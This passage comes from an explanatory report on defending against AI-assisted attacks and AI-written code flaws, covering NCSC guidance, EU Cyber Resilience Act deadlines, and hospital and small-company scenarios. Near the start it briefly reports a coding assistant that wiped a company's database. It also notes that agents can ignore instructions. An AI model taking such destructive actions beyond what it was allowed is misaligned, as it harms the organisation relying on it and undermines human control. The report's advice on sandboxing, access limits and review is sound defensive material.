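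The coding agent can also do damage. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, points out that these agents run commands, install packages and upload code, and that many developers let them do so without approving each action. The agent then has all of the developer's permissions. Lawfare mentions a coding assistant that wiped a company's database.

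Telling an AI agent not to touch a database is weak protection, because the model may misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it. Withholding the database password is safer. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC recommends sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. According to DIGIT's summary of its guidance, the agency also warns against relying on prompts alone and distinguishes three levels of human involvement: people approve each action beforehand, watch and intervene, or do not review the agent's work. Higher-risk uses call for human oversight and named people responsible for the agent.

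Naming someone to fix flaws matters because a flaw can stay open for months when nobody knows whose job it is. This is a particular danger for organisations that replace rented software with tools they build using AI. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* gives the NCSC's account of developers who built such replacements in hours. The supplier used to handle maintenance and security, but someone in the organisation now has to do so for as long as the tool is in use.

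Official advice on AI-written code is less settled than advice on defending networks. The NCSC said in March that no one yet knew exactly what would make a future of vibe coding safer. Researchers have measured how prompts and reviews by models affect AI-written code. The case for the other controls rests mostly on long experience with human-written software. That experience is a reasonable basis because a stolen key or a missing permission check does the same harm whoever wrote the code.

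### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is making some of this a legal duty. It applies, with some exceptions, to hardware and software that connects directly or indirectly to a network. Manufacturers have to build security into their products and deal with vulnerabilities during the support period. They are responsible whether their programmers or a model wrote the code.

These are the main dates in European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable and in NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026):

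| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its first guidance |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must start reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Target for having enough bodies to check products |
| 30 October 2027 | More technical standards due |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act applies in full |

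The last batch of standards is due only six weeks before the Act applies in full, so manufacturers who wait for it will have very little time. They do have more than 80 pages of guidance from the Commission. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to refer to it to interpret the Act consistently.

A manufacturer that learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when it finds out, and weekends count. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The duty also covers flaws in other companies' components, once the manufacturer has confirmed that its own product is affected. This includes an exploited flaw in a package that its coding agent chose, even if no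 employee had heard of the package.

Products that went on sale before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the design rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, but they are not exempt from reporting. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report continues after support for a product ends, whereas the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. Customers may therefore benefit from a warning about an old product but have no right under the Act to a fix.

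The reporting rules cannot prevent the first attack, because they apply only once someone is exploiting a flaw. They may help prevent later attacks by getting a warning to national response teams within a day. The design rules could do more about AI-written flaws, but most manufacturers do not have to follow them yet.

### Where the two jobs compete and overlap

| | AI-assisted attacks | AI-written flaws |
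|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Whoever runs the system | Whoever writes the software or chooses to buy it |
| When | All the time, including nights and weekends | Before release and at every later change |
| How to measure success | Number of exposed systems; hours from fix to installation; time from alert to containment | Serious flaws found after release; share of high-risk changes that a person has reviewed |
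| What goes wrong | A patch breaks a service; nobody acts on an alert; staff forget a machine exists | A reviewer approves code without reading it; tests cover only normal use; a repair adds a new flaw |

The number of hours between a fix's release and its installation is a clearer measure of success than the number of attacks blocked or flaws found. A company blocks more attacks when more people attack it and finds more flaws when it searches harder, so a rise in either number could be good or bad.

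Installing updates and reviewing new code both require engineers who understand the company's systems. Suppose a small team has 150 hours a week and spends 30 installing updates and 40 reviewing new code. If AI doubles the number of updates and the amount of code, the two jobs take 140 hours and leave 10 for everything else.

Searching for new flaws with AI can make this worse. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to ask first what they wanted to achieve and whether AI was the best way to do it. An organisation with a backlog of updates already has a list of flaws that attackers know about. It should usually install those updates on its exposed systems before looking for undiscovered flaws, particularly in software it doesn't maintain.

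Several measures help with both problems. Putting an internal tool behind a sign-in page hides its flaws from strangers, whether a person or a model wrote the code. A software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, shows a company which of its products need an urgent update. It can also reveal a strange package that an AI tool added. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* lists software bills of materials among the NCSC's recommendations.

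Good automatic tests may be the best investment, because they also make patching faster. A company that can check in twenty minutes whether its product still works can install an urgent update the same day. Without such tests, it has to choose between a slow manual check and the risk of an outage.

Chismon suggests using AI to harden critical applications that have reached the end of their life, or to rewrite parts of them in a safer language. That would protect their owners from attackers, but the new code would need the same review as any other AI-written code.

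The pressure to patch quickly makes it tempting to let AI write the patches too. If a company used AI to patch 100 flaws, and the patches failed at the rates found in the two studies of AI-written fixes described earlier, 50 of the flaws would still be open and about 15 patches would add a new issue, but the company's records would show all 100 as fixed.

A company can avoid much of this by keeping a test that demonstrates each flaw and running it before and after the patch. It should also run its ordinary tests, since a patch can remove a flaw by breaking the feature. If there is no time for either, switching off the affected feature for a day is often safer than releasing an unchecked patch.

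### A hospital with old internet-facing equipment

A hospital might store X-rays on a ten-year-old server that doctors can reach over the internet to view images from home. The manufacturer no longer supports the server, and the hospital cannot see or change its code.

The hospital should first stop strangers from reaching the server, because there will never be a patch to install and because blocking access also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. It could put the server behind a VPN that requires a passkey, which might take a day and would let doctors keep working from home. If the VPN takes longer, the hospital has to weigh a few days without remote access against the risk of an attack, and the doctors who use the images should have a say.

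Next, the hospital should assume that someone may already have got in. Its staff should look for signs of an intruder, change any passwords stored on the server, and separate the server from patient records and other important systems. Otherwise an intruder who got in last month can carry on despite the new VPN.

The hospital can then turn to the equipment that still gets updates, starting with the VPN. It should also practise restoring the images from a backup and treating patients while the images are unavailable.

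Automatic defence needs more care in a hospital than in an office. Disconnecting a receptionist's laptop is easy to reverse and does little harm, so by Chismon's factors software could do it alone. Disconnecting a machine that is monitoring a patient could be dangerous, so a clinician should be involved in the decision.

The lasting solution is to replace the server or bring it back into support, and both need money. The Cyber Resilience Act will not force the manufacturer to repair it, because the duty to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period, and separate EU rules cover medical devices. The hospital can at least ask how long the next server will be supported before buying it.

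### A small company that releases AI-written code every day

A hypothetical company of six people runs a booking app for hairdressers. Coding agents write nearly all of the app, and the company releases a new version every working day. A large cloud provider runs the servers and installs most of the updates, so the company's own code is probably the easiest way for attackers to get in.

Its first step should be to stop the agents from releasing code directly. Every change should pass automatic checks for leaked keys, unapproved packages and flaws that let customers see one another's bookings. A person should also approve any change to sign-in, payments or personal data. The agents can still write any amount of code, but they should not have a password for the live database or be able to turn off the checks.

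The company should set up checks on new releases before having a model review all its existing code. Suppose 1% of its 250 releases a year contain a serious flaw, which is two or three flaws a year. Checks that catch 60% of them would reduce that to about one a year for as long as the company keeps running the checks. A single review of the existing code would also be useful, but it would not cover anything released from the next day on.

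The company can be stricter than it may think, because most changes to a booking app, such as new colours or a different calendar, do not touch the risky parts. A person might have to read only one or two changes a day. The company can also avoid writing some of the riskiest code by using an established service for sign-in and payments.

Releasing every day helps security because a company used to it can get a fix to customers within hours. The company also needs a quick way to restore the previous version when a fix goes wrong, and a named person to receive reports of flaws. If it offers the app to customers in the EU, that person already has only 24 hours to report an exploited flaw, so someone else has to cover when they are away.
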